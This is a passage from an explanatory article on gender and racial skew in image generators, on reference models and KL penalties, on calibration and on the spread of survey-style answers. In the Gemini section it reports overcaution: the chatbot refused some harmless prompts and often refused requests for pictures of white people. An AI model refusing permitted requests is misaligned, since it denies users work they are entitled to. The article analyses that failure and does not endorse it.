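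For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 people in the US search Google for descriptions of 22 occupations each. One group searched for pictures, another for text in Google News, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group, and reading text made no measurable difference. The effect was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. A test of unconscious associations gave a result in the same direction, but Guilbeault and colleagues call it only suggestive.

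*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes four survey experiments that, unlike that one, included a deliberately balanced set of pictures. Participants saw six pictures, either from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL or from a version altered to give more varied people. In one experiment, the ordinary pictures all showed men, while half of the varied ones showed women. People who saw the varied pictures gave less biased answers than people who saw no pictures. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference, so labelling pictures as AI-generated may do little to weaken their influence.

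Pictures influence beliefs, at least modestly and in the short run, but this can't settle which beliefs a developer should encourage. Someone who wants viewers to know the actual makeup of a workforce can cite the experiments, and so can someone who wants viewers to see a job as open to everybody.

### Matching real-world shares

The case for real-world shares runs as follows:

1. Someone who asks for "a doctor" wants a believable member of that occupation.
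2. Viewers partly learn who does a job from pictures of it.
3. What they learn should be accurate.
4. Workforce statistics are the best available record of who does the job.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, measured two generators against this target, using US labour statistics for 2022. The share of women was within five percentage points of the official figure for only 8 of 43 occupations with DALL·E 2 and 7 with Stable Diffusion. But the correlation between generated and official shares was 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. The generators put the occupations in roughly the right order but got most of the shares wrong, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a generator meets the target.

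The main difficulty with matching real-world shares is that prompts rarely specify which population to match. Women's share of US chief executives was 27% in Langston's figures, 31% in the 2023 statistics that Gupta and Brown used, and 33% in Zheng and colleagues' newer ones. A generator that matched the oldest figure would be six percentage points below the newest.

The choice of country can matter more. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compares five image models with German employment statistics instead of American ones. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares eight models with the world's population. Three of the eight drew White faces more than 80% of the time, against a world share of about 11%. A generator that drew White faces 60% of the time would roughly match the US population but would still draw them at more than five times their world share.

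Defenders of real-world shares can reply that a developer could publish the statistics it uses and infer the country from the prompt or the user's location. They can add that the statistics change little from year to year compared with the size of generators' errors. A generator that depicts 10% of CEOs as women is wrong whether the true figure is 27% or 33%. This is a good reply for gender within one country, but it is less convincing for race when an English prompt could come from anywhere, because the target shares then depend mostly on which country the developer chooses.

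Pictures can match a chosen share and still portray the groups differently. Kay and colleagues found that search results made people of the minority gender in an occupation look less professional. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images in which women looked younger than men across occupations.

### DALL·E 2 and the world's population

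OpenAI chose a real-world target for DALL·E 2 in July 2022, when it announced a technique to make the model's pictures of people better reflect "the diversity of the world's population" (*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, 2022). The technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It worked outside the model, unlike the reweighting of DALL·E 2's training data.

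Users soon found evidence that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of the prompt, and the model had drawn it as the text of the sign. An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the company added a race and a gender to underspecified prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

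These weights come from real statistics about people in general rather than people in the job. About half of the world's people are women, so the system would specify a woman in about half of its "CEO" prompts, while US workforce figures would give about a third. OpenAI's target was therefore almost the same as equal shares for gender, but quite different for race, because the world's racial groups vary greatly in size.

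OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also doesn't show that the pictures matched the world's population.

OpenAI described no numerical target for the mix of people in DALL·E 3's images when it released the model in 2023. ChatGPT rewrote open-ended prompts to describe more varied people, and OpenAI accepted that the result might not match the make-up of any particular culture or region. Early versions sometimes overdid the rewriting, adding people to scenes or giving human traits to things that weren't human. Without a stated target, outsiders can measure the mix but can't tell whether OpenAI intended it.

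### Drawing every group equally often

An argument for equal shares starts from the request instead of the workforce:

1. "A doctor" gives no reason to prefer one group over another.
2. Without such a reason, a default should treat groups alike.
3. Treating groups alike means drawing them equally often.

Its supporters can add Zheng and colleagues' point that workforce shares partly result from discrimination.

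*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) aims for equal shares without retraining the image generator. For each picture, it picks a group at random, with equal probability, and shifts the generator's internal signals toward that group. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, women's share of CEOs rose from 3.0% to 48.3%, and men's share of nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%. For race, the target is 20% each for White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino people. With Stable Diffusion XL, the average distance from that target fell from 17.2 percentage points to 4.2.

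The 20% comes from the number of categories on the list. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, has seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Equal shares would then be 14.3% each. With the same request and the same world population, the share of White people in the pictures would fall from 20% to 14.3%, and the share of East and Southeast Asian people together would rise from 20%, as a single "Asian" group, to 28.6%.

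Real-world shares are less sensitive to how a developer divides people into groups. If a population is 12% East Asian and 8% Southeast Asian, those people make up 20% of it whether the developer counts them as one group or two. Under equal shares, splitting a group raises its combined share and lowers every other group's.

The developer also has to decide which attributes to equalise. Gaintseva and colleagues apply the method to three age groups, three body types and whether people wear glasses. Equal shares for all of these would make a third of pilots elderly and give half of them glasses. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) describes a user who wanted pictures of children in science and technology with an even mix of genders and ethnicities. The tool's parity option equalised age too, and one of the five new pictures showed an older woman.

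Supporters of equal shares can answer that real-world shares also need categories, and that equal shares avoid the choice of country and year. This is persuasive for gender, because two categories cover most people and 50% is a stable target. It is less persuasive for race, because although both approaches need a list of categories, equal shares depend on that list far more.

Equal shares may also make users less satisfied. Kay and colleagues found that people rated search results higher when the gender mix matched the occupation's stereotype. They expected people to rate balanced results lower at first, though preferences might change as people got used to them.

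### Letting the context decide

A prompt can settle who should appear without leaving any mix to choose. "A Black teacher" does so explicitly, and "the Founding Fathers of the United States" does so through history. The argument for a context-dependent rule has these premises:

1. Prompts differ in how much they settle about the people in the picture.
2. Where a prompt settles the matter, showing someone else is an error, however good the generator's average.
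3. A correction that applies one mix to every prompt will make such errors.

An overall average can hide errors in images of historical groups. Suppose 90 of 100 test prompts leave gender open and 10 describe historical groups that were all male. A generator that draws women half the time on every prompt averages 50% women, but half of its historical pictures are wrong. A generator that draws only men for the historical prompts and equal shares for the rest averages 45%, so it scores worse on a test of overall parity.

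Gaintseva and colleagues handle the explicit cases with a gate, which measures how strongly the generator's internal signals already point to one of the groups. If the signal is strong enough, the method leaves the picture alone. Without the gate, no more than about 73% of the pictures for prompts such as "a male nurse" showed a man, compared with about 99.5% with it. The gate also reduced the average distance from equal shares on open prompts, from 9.5 to 5.1 points. Their main tests used prompts that named the attribute. A prompt such as "a pope" is harder because the attribute has to be inferred from facts about popes.

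### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era (Michigan Public, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, 2024). Gemini also often refused requests for pictures of white people. Google then stopped Gemini from producing any pictures of people.

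Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, named two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

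Raghavan still defended showing a range of people for prompts such as "football players". He said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what it describes. Google endorsed a context-dependent rule after the failure, but Raghavan did not say what share of the images each group should have when the prompt doesn't specify one.

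Google's account doesn't make the mechanism clear, because "tuning" could mean further training or a change to the chatbot's instructions. Gemini passed prompts to a separate image model, Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) suggests that instructions to diversify people affected the prompts at this stage, but notes that Google had not confirmed this. The reporter also asked for people from medieval England in ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, and got historically accurate pictures. This suggests that the diversification came from Gemini's handling of prompts rather than Imagen 2's weights, though the test was informal and the two tools may have differed in other ways.

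An ordinary KL-penalised reward would also be unlikely to produce these pictures. Suppose the image model drew a woman for 0.1% of "a pope" prompts. A reward strong enough to move CEO images from 10% women to 50% multiplies the odds of a woman by nine, so it would raise the pope figure to only about 0.9%. Adding "female" to half of the prompts could raise it to nearly 50%. Frequent errors on prompts with an obvious answer are therefore more likely under prompt rewriting, or under training toward a fixed share on every prompt. But people share the most striking pictures, so nobody outside Google knows how frequent the errors were. The case shows that showing a range of people on too many prompts causes errors, but it isn't a documented failure of a KL penalty.

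Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff a relaunch within weeks, but it took about six months. In August 2024 Google began letting users generate pictures of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users and English prompts.

### Measuring the cost to historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested for the same problem in models they could still use. They built 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled who took part, using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

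Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a phrase encouraging diversity. One phrase was "from diverse racial groups", and the other asked for a picture as if anyone could have taken part regardless of race. Both had matching versions for gender. They used FairFace to label the faces. In the table, accuracy is the share of all possible groups whose presence or absence a picture showed correctly. The last column converts their diversity measure into the number of racial groups per picture beyond those actually present at the event. Ranges cover the results for the two phrases.

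| Prompt to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy, race | Accuracy, gender | Surplus racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 78.4% | 1.3 |
| With a diversity phrase | 56.4–56.6% | 69.7–71.7% | 2.0–2.2 |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 70.0–71.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| Diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 77.5–79.3% | 1.0 |

The diversity phrases lowered accuracy by about eight points for race and seven to nine for gender. With Stable Diffusion, the loss was three to five points for race and about one or less for gender. Wan and colleagues' headline figure is larger, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, but it averages two relative increases for DALL·E 3, 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender increase is so large because divergence was close to zero with the plain prompts. All four gender scores for one phrase are also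 identical for the two models to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so the race results are better evidence.

Even plain prompts produced 1.3 too many racial groups per picture, so the diversity phrases made an existing problem worse. Some of this excess may come from FairFace mislabelling faces.

The last row of the table shows the proposed remedy, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages about the event and adds instructions to the image prompt about who was there. Racial accuracy was then higher than with plain prompts, even though the diversity phrase was still present. The test favours the remedy, because Wan and colleagues used the same retrieval process to make the labels. It still shows that a request for diversity need not reduce historical accuracy if the system first looks up the facts.

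Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overcorrection* that most of the models they tested showed too little variety on open prompts, while many methods for adding variety changed attributes that the prompt had specified. Methods that took the context into account, including prompt rewriting, did better on both counts. Prompt rewriting is therefore not a mistake in itself, even if it caused Gemini's errors.

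### When language models treat groups too alike

Language models show a related problem. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half. One question asks whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians. Another asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

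They use two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is the share of questions on which the model draws a distinction where one is required and it picks the right group. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always draws a distinction, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness.

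Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. A model that ignores group differences could pass 32 of the 37 older fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

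Adding instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither gender was. Instructions to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. A general instruction seems to make a model draw more or fewer distinctions without teaching it where they belong. These models are now old, and some of the questions depend on contested values, such as whether to increase a group's representation in a job. But the factual questions, whose answers don't depend on the developer's values, show the same pattern.

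### The prompts that context can't settle

A context-dependent rule determines when a developer should leave a picture alone, but not what mix of people to use for "a doctor". Its results also depend heavily on how the system decides that a prompt is open. Prompts like "a CEO in 1955" or "a doctor in Tokyo" make some people much more likely than others but rule out very few with certainty. The system will ignore the setting if it treats these prompts as fully open, and will exclude people who were really there if it treats them as settled.

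Equal shares and real-world shares both need the context-dependent rule, since neither gives sensible results for the prompt "a pope" without it. The rule is therefore a first step and not a full alternative to them. The developer still needs a default for prompts whose context doesn't determine who the image should show.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving users several options when a request is ambiguous, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence with no gender. An image generator could similarly show several pictures, but independent draws don't guarantee variety. If each picture of a CEO has a 31% chance of showing a woman, a set of four will show only men 23% of the time. That figure is 6% with equal shares and 66% with the original 90/10 generator. An interface could avoid this problem for gender by always showing two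 women and two men, but four pictures can't include all seven racial groups.

For gender, equal shares are a reasonable default when a user only wants an illustration. The target is stable, and the experiments suggest that seeing one set of pictures changes people's beliefs about the workforce only slightly. Workforce shares are better when the pictures are meant to describe an occupation, as in a report on who runs American companies. For race, equal shares depend too much on the list of categories to be a good default. Population shares are easier to defend, provided the developer says which population it used and lets the user choose another.

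## How a wrong reference shows itself, and how to test for it

If a generator still draws men for 90% of "a CEO" prompts after training, the cause may be the reference, the reward or the length of training. The reward, the reference and the penalty jointly define the target of training, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, so a developer can't tell from one trained model which of them is wrong. To find out, the developer needs several runs that differ in one setting at a time.

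### Four kinds of wrong reference

| Error | Visible sign | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | Outputs match the population behind the reference but miss the one that users mean | DALL·E 2's filtered training data |
| Wrong model snapshot | The model keeps one checkpoint's habits or gaps, or its reward stalls while the penalty grows | Distilled references that had lost a behaviour |
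| Wrong target | Outputs hit the chosen number, but a separate measure comes out badly | Matching a population's false belief about antibiotics |
| Suitable target in the wrong place | Open prompts look right, and errors cluster on prompts with a settled answer | Gemini's historical pictures |

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that models trained on automatically checked answers stop improving after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference snapshot comes to dominate the objective. ProRL deals with this by resetting the reference. A stall only suggests that the reference is wrong, since the reward also stops rising when the model has learned all it can. A short run without the penalty helps to distinguish these causes, provided the developer measures true quality and not just the reward.

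A wrong target is the hardest error to notice because the usual measurements look good. Smith and colleagues warn that a generator can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group worse, for instance by drawing its members less faithfully. To detect a target used in the wrong place, the developer has to sort the results by type of prompt.

### Faults that look the same

Suppose the developer wanted 30% women and got 15%. The reference may contain too few women, but using β = 2 instead of 0.74 with the 90/10 reference would also give 15%. A reward model that fails to recognise some of the women would also lower their share.

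Unfinished training is easy to mistake for a strong pull toward the reference, because the policy usually starts as a copy of it. If the share of women is still changing when training stops, the developer should train for longer before looking for another cause. The generator may also be producing the right mix while the counting software miscounts the women in it.

### Varying the penalty weight

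Taking logarithms of the ratio formula gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

This is a straight line in 1/β, with an intercept set by the reference and a slope set by the reward gap. Training the same model at several values of β can therefore separate the two effects. The table shows the share of answer A at the optimum in three cases.

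| Source of the skew | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 73/27, equal rewards | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Reference 50/50, A scores 0.1 more | 52% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Reference 90/10, B scores 0.1 more | 89% | 77% | 55% | 6% |

At β = 0.1 the three models look similar. As β falls, the skew from the reference stays constant, while the skew from the reward gap grows. In the last row the two skews oppose each other, and the preference switches to B at β = 0.1/ln 9 ≈ 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same calculation to predict a switch at β ≈ 0.132 in a simulation, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

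The test detects a reward gap but doesn't show whether the gap is a mistake. If A is the better answer, its share should rise as β falls. Someone still has to compare the two answers and decide whether they deserved equal scores.

A growing skew can also appear when rewards are equal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can only approximate the ideal optimum. Suppose it can reach a varied policy that is right 95% of the time and lies 1 nat from the reference, or a narrow one that is right 99% of the time and lies 5 nats away. The objective is 0.95 − β for the first and 0.99 − 5β for the second, so the narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.01, even though the correct answers it drops earn the same reward as those it keeps.

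Repeating each run with different random seeds helps distinguish a false reward gap from a chance lead early in training. A false reward gap should favour the same answer nearly every time. If the winning answer changes from run to run, the cause is more likely a chance early lead, the process Sinha and colleagues describe.

### Swapping the reference

The more direct test is to change the reference and hold the reward, β and starting model fixed. According to the formula, the odds in the trained model should change by the same factor as the odds in the reference. For the CEO generator at β = 1, replacing the 90/10 reference with a 70/30 one multiplies the reference odds of a woman by 3.86, so the share of women in the trained model's output should rise from 23% to 54%. If it barely moves, either the reference wasn't responsible or training stopped too early.

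Developers usually start the policy from the reference, so changing the reference also changes the starting model unless they deliberately keep it fixed. Liu and colleagues kept the starting models fixed when they tried stronger references for DPO, but they let β differ between references, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the reference.

A model trained only on data has no β to vary, but you can still test its reference by swapping it for another. OpenAI did this when it compared two copies of GLIDE. A swap can show that a reference caused a skew, but not which of the two references is better.

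### Circular evaluation

Reporting a model's distance from the reference as evidence of success is circular, because a model that perfectly copies a wrong reference has a distance of zero from it.

Xiao and colleagues' results with Llama-2-7B at β = 1 are an unintended example. The ordinary KL penalty left the model only 0.01 from the reference, closer than any version of their own method, but gave the worst mismatch with the reward model's preferences. The version with the smallest mismatch was 0.07 from the reference. A developer who looked only at distance from the reference would have picked the model that matched preferences least well.

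Their second standard is not fully independent either, because their method trains toward the same reward model that defines the preferences. A stronger check would be new comparisons by people who played no part in training the reward model.

Even closeness to the reference depends on how the developer measures it. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL during reinforcement learning. Raising the penalty weight β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which was the direction penalized, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The model could therefore look close to the reference by the measure it was trained on, even if it had lost some of the reference's behavior.

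A useful second standard comes from a source the developer didn't use for the reference, the reward or the test labels, and the developer should choose it before seeing the results. For a generator tuned to US workforce shares, the second standard could be accuracy on historical prompts, or ratings from users in the countries where the generator is sold. If the generator does well on the workforce shares and badly on the second standard, at least one of the two doesn't suit the use. The second standard could be the wrong one, so the developer needs to argue from the generator's use which one to reject.

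### Measuring the share

If a generator draws women in a fraction p of its pictures, a sample of n pictures estimates p with a 95% margin of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An observed 50% in 100 images therefore has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and reducing it to one point takes about 9,600. A sample of 100 can't show which figure for women's share of US chief executives a generator matches, 27%, 31% or 33%, and even 1,000 images leave a margin of about three points.

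More images don't correct a biased classifier. Suppose it labels 5% of men as women and 10% of women as men. A generator that really draws 10% women will appear to draw

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

however many pictures the developer counts. If the error rates are known, the developer can reverse the calculation: (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. But error rates from photographs may not apply to generated faces, and they may differ between age groups or skin tones.

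It's also unclear what a correct label would be. A classifier labels people by their appearance, and a generated person has no gender or ethnic identity apart from that. A label can at most match how viewers would see the picture, so the developer should check the classifier against people's judgements of generated images. Those judgements may also vary between viewers.

### Stating a target and stating a tolerance

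Smith and colleagues distinguish *target fairness*, which specifies an ideal mix and measures the distance from it, from *threshold fairness*, which adds a tolerance and a pass-or-fail rule. They consider a target enough for exploratory studies and model comparisons. Someone who claims to have achieved fairness or certifies a model for release needs a threshold set in advance, because otherwise any reduction in the gap can be presented as success.

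Suppose the target is 50% women, the tolerance is five points, and a model passes only if its whole 95% interval lies between 45% and 55%. If 50 of 100 images show women, the interval is about 40–60%, so the model doesn't pass. If 500 of 1,000 do, the interval is about 47–53%, and it passes. If 530 of 1,000 do, the interval is about 50–56%, and the rule has to specify whether that means failure or more sampling.

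Few studies set both a target and a cutoff. Smith and colleagues name two as the clearest examples, and several others that have a target but no cutoff. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, and their survey lists Naik and Nushi's work under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. Naik and Nushi set a five-point tolerance for each occupation, but not how many occupations a generator must get right to pass.

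A threshold makes a claim testable, but the target can still be wrong. Smith and colleagues found that most studies barely justify their targets, and a generator can pass a strict test even when its target is unjustified.

### Loss of calibration in language models

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. GPT-4 is the usual historical example of post-training damaging calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the model after RLHF was less so. The two did equally well on multiple-choice exams on average, so lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation. But OpenAI withheld the details of its training method and didn't compare different references or rewards, so the report doesn't identify which part of post-training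 was responsible.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effects of post-training and the chat format separately, using six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for the base models, 19 for the tuned models without the chat format and 22 with it, so post-training is the main cause of the larger gap and the format adds to it. Models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how they were asked about their confidence. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the reference from that of the reward.

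Researchers have suggested that the way answers are rewarded may cause overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not present it as an experimental result.

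Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, come closer to isolating a cause. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Their theory explains why base models do well on this measure. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence would reduce the ordinary training loss, so ordinary training tends to remove the error, but preference training doesn't necessarily do so.

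In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and supervised fine-tuned models were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO normally uses the fine-tuned model as its reference. If it did here, the overconfidence did not come from the reference, which had much less of it. This suggests that the preference objective was responsible, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, so the effect of a changed prompt can be mistaken for an effect of training.

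*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used pretrained models to adjust the confidence of tuned ones. This cut the calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A pretrained model is evidently useful as a second standard for confidence, but these improvements don't show what caused the tuned models' miscalibration.

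### How well models match the spread of human answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared the answers of nine models, all now old, with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions. Its score is 1 for a perfect match and accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. Compared with self-described moderates, the base model davinci scored 0.79, and text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, scored 0.71. Text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option.

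The score combines two problems, since a model can lean toward the wrong group or give one group's most common answer every time. To separate them, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers toward its most common view. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates.

The direction of the lean also changed. The base model matched people with incomes under $30,000 better than those with incomes over $100,000, and text-davinci-003 did the reverse. This reversal is hard to attribute to a pull toward the base model. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the workers who gave feedback for InstructGPT, which would suggest that the reward or the demonstrations caused the change. But Santurkar and colleagues say they can't draw that conclusion, because the data and workers behind the commercial models weren't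 public. They also describe their survey questions as a probe and warn against treating a perfect match as the goal.

Later measurements show how much the answer depends on the method. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when giving individual answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise notes that a model's answer probabilities concentrate on one or two options, while the distribution it states is closer to the human one. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the match with individual respondents varied strongly with how the researchers generated the answers.

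The choice of distance matters as well. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on security surveys. The models matched the experts closely by Jensen–Shannon divergence but much less closely by a chi-squared measure, partly because they gave rare options too much probability. If 1% of people choose an option and a model chooses it 10% of the time, one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (in bits) is 0.97, while 1/(1 + χ²) is 0.55.

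Accuracy at predicting individual answers cannot replace either distance. On one survey in *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o predicted 46.6% of answers correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted 42.1%, yet GPT-4o's overall distribution was further from the human one. Adding examples to the prompt brought both models closer to the human distribution without retraining. None of these comparisons varied the reference or the reward, so they measure the mismatch but do not show what causes it.

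The best evidence about the cause comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They stated the target distribution in the prompt, which avoided disputes about the right population. Asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls, though it could describe the 70/30 split correctly. On 100 real survey questions, answers from simulated respondents differed from the human distribution by 0.46, so 46% of the probability would have to move to match it. Asking GPT-4o to describe the distribution cut the difference to 0.22.

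Jang and colleagues then measured the error on stated targets at each stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model. It rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checked answers. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developers describe no RLHF stage, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. More training alone doesn't explain this, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than its base, while the instruction-tuned version did far worse. The error also rose when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from instruction tuning, and fell when they scaled them down.

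These results point to instruction tuning as a cause of the loss of spread, and they show that the loss doesn't require a KL penalty toward a reference model. They don't rule out the reference as a cause, because the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning are also a reference. If each prompt comes with a single model answer, training does little to make the model spread its probability. Jo's experiment fits this explanation, since fine-tuning with the same kind of loss on the full spread of survey answers brought a model closer to the human distribution. Jo used a different model and different questions, so a firm test would train one base model on both kinds of demonstration and compare the results.

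## Who chooses the reference

Tests can show that a reference doesn't suit a model's use, but someone still has to pick a better one. Several people usually share that choice without discussing it. If an image generator draws women for 23% of "a CEO" prompts, the figure may depend on an engineer who froze a checkpoint, a team that filtered the training pictures and a contractor who rated outputs, even if none of them thought about CEOs.

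| Who chooses | What they control | Who can see the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The checkpoint used as the reference policy, and β | Readers of a technical report, if the company publishes one |
| Data teams | Which examples stay in the data, and with what weight | Usually only the company |
| Paid raters | Demonstrations and comparisons | Usually only the company |
| Product policy staff | Targets and prompt rewriting for open prompts | Users who notice odd outputs |
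| Users | The prompt, and sometimes a declared target | The user |
| Members of the public | Written principles, in occasional exercises | Anyone, if the organisers publish them |
| Governments | Conditions for buying or selling a model | Anyone |

Engineers mostly pick a reference policy for technical reasons, such as its benchmark scores. If the checkpoint with the best coding scores also depicts CEOs as women more often, choosing it will raise the share of women among the CEOs the trained model depicts, though nobody decided on that change.

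Raters have less freedom than the table may suggest. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and wrote their instructions, so the contractors were applying OpenAI's policy when they wrote demonstrations and compared outputs.

### Research that leaves the target open

Researchers who build correction methods often leave the choice of reference distribution to someone else. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) steers each new picture using a record of earlier ones. If most earlier pictures of programmers show men, the system pushes the next one toward showing a woman. In their ethics statement, the researchers treat the definition of a fair distribution as out of scope because it may depend on how the system is used.

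This division of labour is reasonable for a paper about a method. Kang and colleagues tested targets from 0% to 100% men, but their main tests set the target at 50%, so "bias" in the headline results means distance from equal shares. A developer who copies the set-up also adopts that target.

The scores are hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the gap from a 50% target can't exceed 0.5, yet unmodified Stable Diffusion 2 scores 0.734 for gender. The published scores must be on some other scale, so it is safer to use them to rank methods than to measure distance from the target.

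### What companies disclose about image models

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a commercial image model. OpenAI used prompts that didn't specify people's attributes, such as "a doctor", and generated 20 samples for each. The table shows the results for pictures of individuals. Entropy is 0 when all pictures show one group and 1 when every group appears equally often.

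| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts that produced more than one racial group | 52% | 85% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |

GPT-4o drew women 21% of the time overall, but the share varied widely between prompts. If it had been 21% on every prompt, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders in 20 samples. Only 46% did, so more than half of the prompts produced a single gender all 20 times.

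OpenAI also tested prompts with a settled answer, such as "the founding fathers". GPT-4o's pictures showed the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

OpenAI says its data doesn't suggest that any single balance is correct or ideal. Yet it names higher entropy as a key measure of progress on gender, and entropy is highest at equal shares. If a generator went from showing 31% women CEOs, the workforce figure, to showing 50%, its entropy would rise from 0.89 to 1, and the reverse change would count as a step backwards. Anyone who optimises this measure is therefore training toward equal shares, even if they don't call that a target.

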